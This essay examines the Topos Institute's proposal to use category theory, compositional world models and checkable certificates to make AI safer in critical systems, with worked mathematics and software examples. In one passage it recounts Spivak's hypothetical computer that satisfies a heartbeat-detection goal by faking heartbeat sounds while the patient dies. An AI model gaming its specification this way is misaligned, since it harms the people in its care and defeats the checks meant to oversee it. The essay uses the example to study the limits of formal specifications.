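# Topos Institute's case for applied category theory as a language for safe AI

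## The institute, its mathematics and its claim about AI

The Topos Institute is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with an affiliated organisation in Oxford. Its researchers claim that people can use AI more safely in complicated, high-stakes settings if they first agree on a precise model of the setting and then check the AI's proposals against it. They think the right language for building such models is category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them and how those maps combine.

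### Who Topos are

Brendan Fong and the mathematician David Spivak founded the institute, which launched in October 2019. According to Topos Institute's *Spring 2021 Report* (2021), it raised $1.6 million, hired six PhD researchers and set up offices in two cities in its first year of operation. Fong, the chief executive, has a doctorate in computer science from Oxford. Spivak came to applied category theory through databases. The field uses category theory to describe systems outside pure mathematics, such as software, epidemics or power grids, and the two founders wrote a textbook on it. It is small, with a journal, an annual conference and more than 100 mathematicians, according to Wolchover (2026) in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, who also found plenty of scepticism about it.

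Topos is funded by grants, contracts and gifts. In March 2025, Fong told Eric Gilliam, who writes the blog FreakTakes, that about a third of the institute's money so far had not been tied to a project, and that it had taken on only ten contracts in its history. The early contracts came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Fong estimated that at least half of that money paid for work Topos would have wanted to do anyway. The donors on the institute's *Team* page include the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, and the grant-makers include the US National Science Foundation and Chevron.

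The most important funder here is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical assurance for the work of AI systems. The mathematical physicist John Baez, who once taught Fong, wrote in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that ARIA largely funds Topos's British branch. That branch became a registered charity, Topos Research UK, in January 2026. Given this funding, ARIA's confidence in the approach and Topos's own should not count as independent evidence for it.

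Fong does this work outside a university because, he told Gilliam, universities reward individuals for publications and give them little reason to maintain software for years. He also said that start-ups have to put their investors first. He wants Topos to do the deep research and then maintain the resulting tools as public goods.

### Objects, maps and functors

A category consists of objects, maps between them (mathematicians also say "morphisms" or "arrows"), and a rule for composing maps. If *f* goes from A to B and *g* goes from B to C, then there is a map "*f* then *g*", written *f* ; *g*, from A to C. Every object has an identity map, which changes nothing when composed with another map, and the grouping of three maps in a row makes no difference, so (*f* ; *g*) ; *h* = *f* ; (*g* ; *h*). These are the only requirements, and none of them depends on what the objects are made of. Wolchover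 relays the mathematician Tom Leinster's illustration of the black king in chess, which a saltshaker could replace if it moved and captured as the king does.

Plane tickets make a good worked example. The team behind CatColab, Topos's web application for building formal models, use them in ARIA SgAI Notebook's *Changing the frame*, an essay of September 2026. The US government publishes a sample of airline itineraries as three tables, which amount to tickets, directions of travel, and individual flights. Take a passenger who changes planes once on the way out and once on the way back. There is one ticket, with two directions and four flights. Each flight belongs to one direction and each direction to one ticket, so there are maps from Flight to Direction and from Direction to Ticket, and composing them gives a map from Flight to Ticket. The published data also contain a column that links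 each flight straight to its ticket. The two routes ought to agree:

(Flight → Direction) ; (Direction → Ticket) = (Flight → Ticket)

If a mistake links a flight to this passenger's outbound journey but to someone else's ticket, the equation fails. A program can then find the bad row without any information about aeroplanes.

A functor is a mapping from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and maps to maps, and it must preserve identities and composition: F(*f* ; *g*) = F(*f*) ; F(*g*). The diagram of flights, directions and tickets is a small category. A set of filled-in tables that obeys the diagram is a functor from this category to the category of sets and functions. The functor sends the object Flight to the set of four flights, the object Ticket to the set containing the one ticket, and each arrow to the look-up from one table to another. Tables that include the bad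 row do not form a functor.

One such diagram can also be mapped to another. If a colleague redraws the diagram so that airports become objects in their own right, a mapping between the old and new versions gives a recipe for moving the data across. Much of the attraction for Topos is that a translation between two people's descriptions of the world is defined mathematically and has to meet certain conditions, when it would otherwise be kept in an email or in somebody's head.

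A compositional model combines smaller models by explicit rules, so that the parts and the way they join determine the whole. The smaller models join at interfaces, which are the parts of a system that other systems can connect to, such as its inputs and outputs. Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers, both of Topos, have a general framework for this kind of joining, called the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS).

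The safety claim relies on three more terms. A world model is a formal description of the environment in which an AI system's proposal would act; for a power grid, it might cover generators, lines and demand. A specification is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable, for instance that no line ever carries more than its rated load. A certificate is a mathematical object that a person or a program can check to confirm that the modelled system meets the specification. The certificate covers only what is in the world model, so if the model leaves out a transformer, a valid certificate does not show that the transformer won't catch fire.

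### Fong's argument

Fong gave the UK's power grid as an example. He told Gilliam that AI could help to run the grid and plan new generating sites, but that a failure could do widespread economic damage and kill people.

1. AI systems will increasingly drive actions in the world, sometimes in critical systems such as a national power grid.
2. To use them safely there, people need an appropriately precise model of the system, and the model has to be transparent, interpretable and in some respects verifiable.
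3. No single discipline can write that model, because different experts understand different sides of a complex system.
4. So people need tools for combining models from different fields, without forcing every field into one vocabulary.

Once a team has the tools, it could run the AI in a sandbox, where its proposals can do no harm, and apply theorem provers and other formal methods to the model and the constraints. Fong thinks this could yield "very strong pieces of evidence (almost guarantees)" that a system is safe enough to deploy.

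The forecast about critical systems is empirical, and by now it is the least controversial step. The need for a model is harder to classify. Part of it is close to a logical truth, because nobody can prove anything about a grid without a mathematical description of it. For this reason, the ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), where people in the Safeguarded AI programme publish working notes, treats AI safety guarantees as a modelling problem first. But Fong's premise is about safe use, which is broader than proof, since people also get safety by testing, by restricting what a machine may do, and by learning from accidents. That makes the premise an empirical claim about engineering.

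Fong's other favourite example, the passenger jet, both supports and weakens the premise. Gilliam remarked that aircraft makers keep long-retired engineers on retainer in case somebody needs to know why they made a particular choice decades ago, and Fong agreed that existing technology stores such knowledge badly. Yet the jets have been flying for fifty years. A defence of the premise would have to add that AI changes the situation, perhaps because it can propose changes faster than experienced engineers can review them. That is plausible, but Fong does not argue it in the interview.

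He also has good empirical evidence that no discipline can do the job alone. An oceanographer and an atmospheric physicist both talk about water, but the physicist cares much less about ice and much more about vapour and clouds. A single concept in one field can correspond to a network of relationships in the other. Climate models contain millions of lines of code written by thousands of scientists.

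The same example weakens the last step, because climate scientists have combined their models without category theory. Baez and others told Wolchover that applied category theorists have no influence in climate science, partly because the existing models work well enough. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a category theorist at Tallinn University of Technology, told her that when a mathematician offers modellers firmer foundations, they ask how long it will take.

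The call for tools therefore raises one mathematical question and several institutional ones. A theorem can settle whether there is a well-defined rule for joining models of different kinds, but it won't help answer whether experts will make the effort to learn the tools, who will maintain the software in twenty years, or who gets a say when people negotiate the constraints on a grid.

The premises also don't establish a need for category theory in particular, because they lead only to tools for combining models, and any formalism that could combine them would do. Baez guesses that software based on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify formally. Matteo Capucci, who works on Safeguarded AI, told Wolchover that category theory offers a "modular and compositional" way to build the models.

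The CatColab team give the fullest version of the claim in *Changing the frame*, starting from large language models (LLMs). The team argue that LLMs have made code easy to produce but erode the shared assumptions that hold a software project together, because an LLM takes the easiest path and has no access to what is in the engineers' heads. They propose working within stricter rules, enforced by a type checker, a program that rejects anything that breaks them. People have usually avoided strict rules for fear of getting stuck with them, so the rules must also be easy to change. Category theory is useful here because it treats a change from one set of rules to another as a map in its own right.

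The team also consider an opposing view, that people could stop looking inside formal models and leave them to the LLM, as long as the results pass outside tests. They reply that building models is one of the ways people think, and that handing it over would weaken human capability and agency. This argument concerns what people should want to keep, so someone who cares only whether the system works could accept it and still prefer the outside tests.

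### What "accountable" can mean

Topos researchers often invoke accountability but rarely define it. In *All my relations*, a talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence, Spivak (2024) offered mathematics as a way to ground philosophy "as accountable claims". For AI, the word can mean, fairly specifically, that people can inspect, contest and revise the assumptions against which they check an AI's work.

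The airline data show this on a small scale. The CatColab team found that LLMs are good at suggesting plausible constraints, and that many, but not all, of the suggestions held up against the data. One constraint in the essay, taken from a human-written note on the data, is that every flight and direction on a ticket should have the same reporting airline code. This constraint is a single line in the model, unlike anything in the weights of a neural network. A person who knows the industry can read the line and object to it, a program can test it on the tables, and the team can then keep, amend or discard it.

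Other Topos statements on AI make similar points. In *Abstractions for Real People*, Fong (2025) attributes some AI risks to people acting on abstractions that diverge from what matters in the settings where they are used, and calls for a practice of abstraction that values accessibility, responsiveness and pluralism. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) describes Topos's first project for ARIA, led by Myers, as aiming to help stakeholders and domain experts work together. In *Category Theory*, an April 2024 talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Kris Brown connected the mathematics to interpretable and adaptable AI systems and to agreement among stakeholders.

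Accountability in this sense applies to the assumptions, and the AI itself can remain just as opaque. It also does not make anyone answerable for a bad outcome, as a court or regulator might. The right to contest an equation is of little use to someone who cannot read it, which is presumably why Fong puts accessibility first.

### The 2021 summit

Topos was talking to AI safety researchers well before ARIA became involved. In May 2021 it held a three-week online summit, "Finding the Right Abstractions", which grew out of exchanges with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical research on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Spivak organised the summit with two safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, and the Long Term Future Fund of the Centre for Effective Altruism funded it. The announcement, Topos Institute's *Finding the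 Right Abstractions* (2021), described a "hammer and nail situation" in which category theorists had tools for making abstractions and safety researchers felt they needed some.

The hope was that category theory could clarify ideas such as agency and control, which AI safety researchers use but have not defined mathematically. In his talk, Spivak proposed focusing less on individual agents and their utility functions (numerical scores for how much an agent wants each outcome). He preferred to start from "distributed intelligence", which includes human minds, cultures, computers and corporations, and from how such systems cultivate strategies.

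Myers compared three attitudes to models. The first is that a single model is true. The second is that there are many equivalent models and reality is whatever they have in common. The third is that the models are not equivalent, and an account of reality has to include a rule for handling their disagreements. Mathematicians have a structure for this, called a sheaf, which tracks how local pieces of information fit together or fail to.

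Libkind distinguished two ways that systems that change over time can interact. "Machines" pass outputs to one another's inputs, while "resource sharers" act on something they share. She conjectured that a "thing" is a system that interacts with other things mostly as a machine does. If that could be made precise, it would bear directly on how to draw the boundary between agents.

In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist and the summit's official recorder, describes a pattern in the conversations. A safety researcher would say that we want to control AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and a category theorist would ask whether the thermostat controls the temperature of the room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh admits that his philosophical sympathies are with the category theorists, but he found the pattern "a bit frustrating"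 on the safety researchers' behalf. In most of the conversations he witnessed, he heard no explicit attempt to move from questioning the concepts to supplying tools. His complaint deserves to be taken seriously because it comes from a sympathiser writing for Topos.

Hirsh's remedy comes from the history of mathematics. Early set theory assumed that any description picks out a set, which Bertrand Russell refuted with the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Mathematicians replaced this universal assumption with a list of permitted ways to build new sets from old ones. They made a similar change to the theory of volume. The Banach–Tarski theorem shows how to cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, which is absurd if every piece has a volume, so mathematicians now specify in advance which pieces have one. Hirsh suggests replacing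 the universal assumptions about truth, intelligence and control with explicit structure that serves the same purpose. For control, this might mean replacing the question of who is in charge with a description of which part of which system can respond to what.

He thought some of the speakers were already doing it. Garrabrant, of MIRI, had made the choice of variables in a causal model part of the mathematics instead of taking them as given. He could then use certain kinds of statistical data to prove that certain causal relationships exist. This is a real result, though it came from a safety researcher. Hirsh proposed a second summit, "Testing the Right Abstractions", to find out whether any of the other abstractions were suited to the job.

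### Spivak on collective intelligence and care

Spivak's interests are much broader than Fong's engineering case, which involves a grid, a team and a set of constraints. In Topos Institute's *Plausible fiction* (2024), he suggests that people could solve shared problems by writing stories that start from the world as it is and arrive at a future they want, without breaking any natural laws or social dynamics. Others then fill in the gaps in the story, and the gaps within those gaps, until somebody is doing the work. Applied category theory is meant to supply the infrastructure for this process, but Spivak acknowledges that exactly how it might work is "a gap which remains to be filled". When he asked the AI model Claude to find three gaps in the essay, it listed this one first. In his talk *Plausible Fiction*, given at a workshop on AI that November, Spivak (2024) said that the mathematics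 he presented would be correct but that its connection to the real world was "currently only fiction".

Spivak's latest essay, *Who cares about a computation?* (2026), contains almost no mathematics. He argues that when Alan Turing modelled the people who did calculations for a living, he left out why they did them. For Spivak, caring about something means seeing a possibility for it and staying faithful to that possibility even when one's model, measurement or goal turns out to be wrong. He thinks present-day computers do not do this, but he expects that somebody will invent one that does. He treats the question as related to the alignment problem but distinct from it, because alignment work is usually about getting a machine to do what we want, while he is asking what it would take for a machine to want anything. "I don't yet have a theory of care," he writes. He argues from definitions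 and thought experiments, and does not propose a test for whether a given machine cares.

Others at Topos share this preoccupation. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) calls on researchers to make explicit the hidden assumptions behind their technology, such as those about cognition and agency. In slides from joint work with Spivak, Rousse (2025) writes that caring "resists complete formalization".

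That last phrase is hard to reconcile with a plan to make AI safer through formal models, as one of Spivak's examples shows. A computer in charge of a patient is told that success means detecting a heartbeat. It may install a device that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. In the terms of Fong's argument, the computer has met its specification, and a certificate to that effect could be valid. A nurse would notice that the measure no longer reflected the patient's condition and would run to the bed. Fong wants people to be able to revise their abstractions when this happens, and good modelling tools might make the revision quick and precise, but on Spivak's account somebody still has to care enough to notice the problem.

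## What the theory proves about systems built from parts

Fong's plan requires joining models that different experts have written, and the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) is a general account of how to do it. Libkind and Myers (2025) begin *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* by conceding that people disagree about what a "system" is, which they don't see as a problem. An engineer may mean a set of differential equations, a computer scientist an automaton, and an epidemiologist a diagram of infections and recoveries. DOTS sets out what each field must specify before anyone can build its large systems from smaller ones.

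### Interfaces, interactions and maps

In DOTS, systems affect one another only through their interfaces. An interaction is a pattern for wiring interfaces together, and it exists separately from the parts, much as a circuit diagram exists separately from the components. Topos Institute's *DOTS from double theories* (2025) describes a "composition map" that combines a collection of systems into a new system, using an interaction that fits their interfaces. The new system also has an interface, so it can be part of a larger system.

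DOTS also has maps between systems. A map might show that one system is a simplified version of another or sits inside it. Libkind and Myers treat a system's possible histories and steady states as maps into it.

An interaction, such as wiring a pump to a tank, makes a new system, whereas a map relates two existing systems. An ordinary category has only one kind of arrow, so Libkind and Myers use a double category, which has two kinds of arrow between the same objects and squares that relate them. The objects are interfaces, the horizontal arrows are interactions, and the vertical arrows are maps that translate one interface into another. A square has an interaction along its top and bottom and a map down each side, and it records that the wiring and translation are compatible.

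Category theorists already had other ways to wire systems together, but Libkind and Myers point out that the two standard approaches left out the maps between systems. Baez and others had added maps, but only between systems with identical interfaces, which rules out even a change of units on a gauge. Courser later allowed the interfaces to differ, but assumed that every interface divides cleanly into inputs and outputs. The name DOTS refers to double operads (an operad is a structure for operations with many inputs), but Libkind and Myers work with a close relative of these and leave the exact comparison for later.

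### Moore machines and lenses

A Moore machine is a simple kind of system that runs in steps. It has a set S of states, a set I of inputs, a set O of outputs, and two functions:

- a readout r: S → O, which gives the output in each state
- an update u: S × I → S, which gives the next state from the present state and the input

Its interface is the pair (I, O). To wire such machines together, Libkind and Myers use lenses. A lens from an inner interface (I, O) to an outer interface (I′, O′) also consists of two functions:

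- f: O → O′, which turns the output of the parts into the output of the whole
- f♯: O × I′ → I, which turns the parts' output and any input from outside into the parts' input

The wired machine keeps the state set S. In state s, its readout is f(r(s)), and an outside input i′ moves it to u(s, f♯(r(s), i′)). To wire several parts together, one first puts them side by side, so a state of the whole is a list with one state from each part. Libkind and Myers give the example of two counters that each hold 0 or 1. If the first counter's output feeds the second, and the first receives a 1 at every step, the pair counts from 0 to 3 and starts again.

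Moore machines are only one family of systems. A "doctrine" of systems is a recipe that takes a small amount of data and produces a full theory, with its own systems, interfaces, interactions and maps. One doctrine covers input-output machines, including those with random updates and those that obey differential equations. Another covers diagrams that can be glued together, such as Petri nets, and a third covers systems joined by shared variables. Corfield (2025), in *DOTS, TQFTs and n-theories*, started an online discussion of the definition, in which Myers called it a "stepping-stone definition" and doubted that it was yet the right one.

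In the same discussion, Baez explained why the difference between doctrines matters in practice. Two disease models might share a variable because both refer to the same infected population, or one might compute an infection rate that the other takes as an input. Baez was helping to write software that needs to handle both cases. He thought an earlier framework of Libkind's, which combines the two kinds of joining, was a step in the right direction but "a bit ad hoc". DOTS gives the two kinds a common form, but mixing them within one model requires further work.

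The theory has stronger results for translation between some kinds of system. Libkind and Myers cite Euler's method, which turns a differential equation into a step-by-step calculation, as an example of a map between theories. A modeller can therefore apply the method to the parts before wiring them together, or to the whole system afterwards, and get the same machine.

### A tank and its controller

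Here is an invented example. A ten-litre tank loses one litre of water at each step, and a controller decides how much flows in. If x is the level and c is the inflow, both in litres, then the next values are:

x′ = x + c − 1

c′ = 2 if x < 5, and 0 otherwise

Both parts are Moore machines. The tank's state and output are its level, and its input is the inflow. The controller's state and output are the inflow setting, and its input is the level. The lens sends each machine's output to the other's input and displays the level to the outside. The left half of the table shows what happens starting from a level of 4 with the valve shut.

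| Step | Level x (litres) | Inflow c (litres) | Level y (half-litres) | Inflow d (half-litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The level always stays between 3 and 6. This is a property of the pair, and nobody could prove it from the tank's equation alone. If the valve sticks at c = 2, the tank still follows the same equation, but it gains a litre at every step and overflows on the seventh.

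Now suppose a colleague measures everything in half-litres, so that y = 2x and d = 2c. The colleague's tank follows y′ = y + d − 2, and the colleague's controller sets d′ to 4 if y < 10 and to 0 otherwise. Doubling is a map from the original tank to the colleague's because taking a step and then doubling gives the same result as doubling and then taking a step: 2(x + c − 1) = 2x + 2c − 2. Doubling is also a map between the controllers, because x is below 5 exactly when 2x is below 10.

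The central guarantee of DOTS is that compatible maps between the parts of two systems give a map between the whole systems formed by wiring those parts together. Here the map sends (x, c) to (2x, 2c), so one can fill in the right half of the table without running the second system.

The word "compatible" is important. Suppose someone converts the tank and the valve to half-litres but leaves the controller's threshold at 5. The level then cycles through 8, 6, 4, 2, 4 and 6 half-litres, so the tank holds between 1 and 4 litres instead of between 3 and 6. Each part still follows its equation, but the number on the wire is in half-litres at one end and litres at the other. No square fits this wiring, and software that checked for one could report the mistake.

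Anyone could verify the tank result by hand. The theorem is useful because it holds for every system, however large, in every doctrine, so programmers could in principle implement the joining once and rely on it everywhere.

The theory also covers behaviour over time. Libkind and Myers define a clock, a Moore machine whose states are the whole numbers and which moves up by one at each step. A map from the clock to another machine gives that machine a state at every step, consistent with its update rule, which is the same thing as a history of the machine. A history of the tank and a history of the controller combine into a history of the pair if they agree along the wires. The rising levels 4, 5, 6, 7 form a valid history of the tank, but no history of the working controller matches it, because the controller shuts the valve after it receives a 5. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic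 categorical systems theories* (2026) extends this treatment to machines with random or undetermined updates.

### Certificates for the parts

Safety proofs need more than histories. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1980s, one proves that a part behaves safely as long as its surroundings meet some condition. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build this method on top of DOTS. For a Moore machine, a certificate consists of a set of safe states, an assumption about inputs and a guarantee about outputs, and it has to pass two checks:

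- if the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, then the next state is safe
- if the state is safe, then the output meets the guarantee

A wiring pattern can have a certificate as well. This requires that the parts' guarantees, together with any assumption about outside input, imply both every part's assumption and the guarantee for the whole. Capucci and Myers prove that connecting certified parts in a certified wiring pattern produces a certified system, and that a certificate for the target of a map gives a certificate for its source. A proof that the half-litre system stays between 6 and 12 therefore gives a proof that the original stays between 3 and 6.

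The tank shows a limit of the first of these results. The rule for joining certificates produces a safe set for the whole by pairing every safe level with every safe valve setting, and no such set can work here. Suppose the safe levels form a range with a top and a bottom. If the safe settings include 2, a tank at the top of the range with the valve at 2 will rise out of it. If the only safe setting is 0, the level will eventually fall below the range. The combined system is safe because of which settings occur with which levels, and separate lists of safe levels and safe settings don't record that. Somebody has to check the system as a single machine, which is easy with six states.

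The modellers can also divide the system differently. If the controller acts instantly and stores no setting, its rule can be part of the wiring. They then certify that the tank's level stays between 0 and 10, assuming that the inflow is 2 when the tank is empty and 0 when it is full. The rule meets this assumption, so the whole system is proved safe without a simulation. The difficulty of the proof depends on where the modellers draw the boundaries between parts, which the theorems don't specify.

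Differential equations raise a similar problem with stability. If dx/dt = 2y − x and dy/dt = 2x − y, then each variable decays to zero when the other is held at zero. When the two are connected, they can grow without limit, since dx/dt = x whenever they are equal. Capucci and Myers handle this with a quantity they call slack. Each connection may use up some of the rate at which the parts settle down, and the whole is stable if enough of that rate remains. This case didn't fit their general method, so they built a separate construction for it.

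Computer scientists have used assume-guarantee reasoning for decades without category theory. Capucci and Myers add a common algebra for several kinds of machine, and rules for moving certificates between them. ARIA paid for this work and for the original DOTS paper, but anyone can check the proofs.

### The missing corner

Libkind and Myers say that one cannot always characterise the behaviour of a whole from the behaviour of its parts. This is a particular problem when behaviour is summarised, for example as a list of the places where a system can settle. *Composition of attractor lattices* (Wehbe, 2026) gives an example that uses only two copies of one short equation.

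The summary is a system's collection of attractors. Each attractor is defined using a region whose states, including those on its edge, all end up in its interior and stay there. The attractor is the largest set inside the region that the system carries exactly onto itself as time passes. For example, in the system dx/dt = x(1 − x), with x from 0 to 1, the points 0 and 1 stay where they are and everything in between moves towards 1. By this definition, the system has three attractors: the empty set, the point 1, and the whole interval.

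Two copies of this system, side by side, move a point around a square. Pairing each attractor of one copy with each attractor of the other gives nine combinations, but any combination that includes the empty set is empty. That leaves five attractors: the empty set, the top right-hand point, the top edge, the right-hand edge and the whole square. But the square also has a sixth attractor, the top and right-hand edges together, which Wehbe calls a "corner".

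The region where at least one coordinate is a half or more shows why the corner is an attractor. Coordinates strictly between 0 and 1 keep rising, so every point in the region moves into its interior. Backwards in time, a coordinate below 1 sinks towards 0, so any point with both coordinates below 1 must have come from outside the region. The only points that have always been inside it are those with at least one coordinate equal to 1, which make up the two edges.

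The two systems don't interact, since each equation contains only its own variable, so Wehbe must be using loose wording when he attributes the corner to their interaction. The corner is missing from the list because "at least one coordinate is 1" is a condition on the pair, and no combination of one set of values for x₁ with one set for x₂ can express it. The tank's safe states had the same problem, although the tank's parts were connected.

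In continuous time, Wehbe recovers all the attractors by adding unions of those already on the list. The corner, for example, is the union of the top edge and the right-hand edge. *Compositionality of Global Dynamics in Product and Skew-Product Systems* (2026) gives the exact rule. A system's attractors, ordered by inclusion, form a lattice, and the lattice for two independent continuous-time systems is the coproduct of their separate lattices. The coproduct is the most general lattice generated by the two, and for two copies of Wehbe's equation it has the required six members.

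In discrete time, which is how Moore machines run, unions of products of the parts' attractors may not give every attractor of the whole system. For example, a lamp that switches between on and off at every step has only two attractors, the empty set and the set of both its states. A pair of such lamps has two further attractors, the set of states in which the lamps match and the set in which they differ, because both lamps switch at every step. Neither is a union of products of the separate lamps' attractors.

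### Adding a logic

DOTS describes how systems fit together, but it does not come with a language for stating what they should do. Nachmany's August 2026 Topos seminar talk, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, illustrates this with a small machine whose states include drinking coffee and practising the Colemak keyboard layout. A person can check whether some input leaves some state unchanged by looking at the diagram, a method Nachmany describes as sloppy but easy. Stating and proving the answer within the theory is harder.

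The proposed solution is a hyperdoctrine, a structure that gives, for each list of variables, such as a state and an input, the collection of statements one can make about them. It also has rules for substituting one expression for another and for saying that something exists. *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines* (Siqueira, 2025) proves that under mild conditions these structures correspond to certain maps between double categories. DOTS also uses double categories, so the result can be applied to specifications for systems built from parts.

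The logic involved, regular logic, is fairly weak. It has "and" and "there exists" but no "or" or "not", so it cannot express a condition such as "the valve is shut or the level is below 10". According to Nachmany, Siqueira is working on stronger logics. Nachmany also lists a next step, which is to work out certificates for particular Moore machines and show that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the desired property. This would be valuable because the link between the formal certificates and the properties engineers care about currently rests mostly on general theory.

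### What the theorems leave to people

Suppose a pipe cracks and the real tank starts to lose three litres at each step. If the level is 4 and the valve is shut, the level drops to 1, and then to 0 even with the valve open. The proof about the model is still correct, but the model no longer describes this tank.

The specification can also be wrong even when the model is right, as in Spivak's example of the heartbeat device. If the only requirement is that the tank never overflows, a controller that keeps the valve shut forever satisfies it.

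Proving a system safe can also take a lot of work. One tank with eleven possible levels and two valve settings has 22 states, but ten of them wired together have more than 26 trillion. Assume-guarantee reasoning can avoid searching through them all, but somebody still has to find assumptions and safe sets that fit together, and for some ways of dividing up a system, none exist. Capucci and Myers work out the algebra and leave practical tools for checking real models to future work.

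## What the software shows: AlgebraicJulia and CatColab

Topos and its collaborators have put some of this mathematics into working software. AlgebraicJulia is a family of open-source packages for scientific modelling in the programming language Julia, and using it requires writing code. CatColab is newer, runs in a web browser, and lets people build models from menus and diagrams. Many of the published examples are epidemic models, and a very small one is enough to show how the software works.

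### An epidemic in two pieces

A Petri net is a diagram of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which use up tokens in some places and produce tokens in others. In an epidemic model, each token can represent a person, and the places can represent being susceptible (S), infected (I) or recovered (R). An infection uses one token from S and one from I and produces two in I. A recovery moves one token from I to R.

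S + I → 2I

I → R

*An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (Libkind, Baas and colleagues, 2022) explains that AlgebraicPetri, the AlgebraicJulia package for Petri nets, stores a net as four linked tables: places, transitions, arrows into transitions and arrows out of them. The infection piece has two places and one transition, with two arrows in and two out. The recovery piece has two places and one transition, with one arrow in and one out. To glue the pieces along I, the modeller states that the two places called I are the same, and the program merges them. The combined net has three places and two transitions, with three arrows into transitions and three out.

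The modeller has to state this because the program doesn't rely on names. Without the gluing, the model would contain two unrelated infected populations, one that never recovers and one that never infects anybody.

The net does not contain any equations yet. A common recipe for producing them is the law of mass action, under which each transition happens at a rate proportional to the product of the numbers in its input places. With an infection coefficient β and a recovery rate γ, the program produces:

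dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

With illustrative values of S = 990, I = 10, β = 0.0005 and γ = 0.1 per day, infections start at 0.0005 × 990 × 10 = 4.95 a day and recoveries at 0.1 × 10 = 1 a day, so I initially grows by 3.95 a day. It stops growing once S has fallen to 200, when infections and recoveries balance.

The program could also apply the recipe to each piece first and then add the contributions to dI/dt, which are βSI from infection and −γI from recovery. Under mass action, the equations are the same whether the program glues the pieces before or after applying the recipe.

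Keeping the diagram separate from the equations also makes the model easier to change. Adding loss of immunity takes one new transition from R to S in the diagram, but it changes two lines of the equations. A programmer who updates only one of those lines will make the model's total population grow or shrink by mistake. Libkind and colleagues argue that ordinary modelling code is full of such bookkeeping, which is slow and error-prone when a pandemic is moving quickly. That is plausible, but they argue it from examples and don't measure the time saved or the errors avoided.

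### The published epidemic models

James Fairbanks and Evan Patterson were already developing Catlab, the package that underlies the rest of AlgebraicJulia, when COVID arrived. Baez (2025) writes in *Double Categories of Open Systems* that they and Micah Halter extended Catlab to Petri nets that can be glued together, and soon recreated part of the UK's main COVID model. He doesn't report that any British modellers used the result.

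The work did attract two epidemiologists, Nathaniel Osgood and Xiaoyan Li, who had helped run COVID modelling in Canada. They pointed out that people in public health use stock-and-flow diagrams more than Petri nets. Both show people moving between groups, but stock-and-flow diagrams allow rates that mass action can't describe. Osgood and Li then worked with the Catlab team on a package called StockFlow, and Osgood's student Redekopp built a web interface for it. This is the best evidence that AlgebraicJulia is useful outside Topos, since professional modellers thought it was worth adapting to their field. But they became co-developers in the process, so their later praise is not independent.

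In their COVID example, Libkind and colleagues combined a model of unvaccinated people, a model of vaccinated people, and a model of how the two groups infect each other. They fitted the result to five months of infection data from the US state of Georgia. The fitted starting population was off by about a factor of ten. They say such a mismatch could prompt modellers to refine one of the pieces and rerun the same fitting code. The software would make that convenient, but modellers would still have to work out which piece was wrong.

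Their malaria example shows the benefit of swapping pieces more clearly. It has one piece for people, one for mosquitoes, and one for the bites that pass the infection between them. Libkind and colleagues tried three versions of the last piece. In the simplest version, malaria died out. In a standard version from the malaria literature, infections settled at a steady level. Adding a delay for the parasite's incubation in mosquitoes led to the same level by a different path. They rightly concluded that the simplest version was unsuitable, but malaria died out in it because of the rates they chose. Its equations are linear, so with higher rates the infections would have grown without limit.

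Maps between nets can also be used to check models. Libkind and colleagues define a small template for mosquito-borne diseases, with one place for hosts and one for mosquitoes, and require every model to map to it. The template has no transition from host to mosquito, so the software rejects a model in which a person turns into a mosquito. The template also rules out transmission from parent to child, so modellers would need to revise it for a disease that spreads this way. The check would not catch someone who glued "infected people" to "infectious people", because both are hosts.

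The nearest thing to a comparison with ordinary practice involves disease models that include travel. The epidemiologist Daniel Citron and colleagues had adapted three standard disease models, by hand, to two patterns of movement between places. AlgebraicPetri can build such combinations automatically by pairing matching parts of a disease model and a travel model. For two of the three disease models, the results mirrored Citron's equations. Libkind and colleagues found that this method leaves modellers much smaller nets to enter by hand, but they didn't measure how long the work took or how many mistakes people made.

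### Physics and planning

Decapodes is an AlgebraicJulia package for physics, developed mainly by Luke Morris at the University of Florida. It solves partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary over space as well as time. Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) describes drawing a system of such equations in CatColab, sending it to Decapodes to solve, and getting back an animation. This work was part of a DARPA programme that aims to use AI to create and maintain complex models and simulators, according to DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling*. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, a set of slides from 2026, covers a newer connection between the two programs. These are developers' demonstrations, and they don't report that physicists outside the project used the results.

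AlgebraicJulia also had an early connection with AI. In September 2022, Angeline Aguinaldo wrote a post for the project called "Using categorical logic for AI planning", where planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The Topos Institute doesn't seem to have continued this work, since no later title in its list of blog posts mentions planning. A June 2023 title includes "compositional world-modeling", which is much closer to the institute's current work for ARIA.

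### CatColab

Topos released the first version of CatColab in October 2024. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) describes it as software for "making models of the world together". A user picks a "logic", such as Petri nets or stock-and-flow diagrams, which determines what the model can contain. The user then writes the model in a shared notebook and runs analyses on it.

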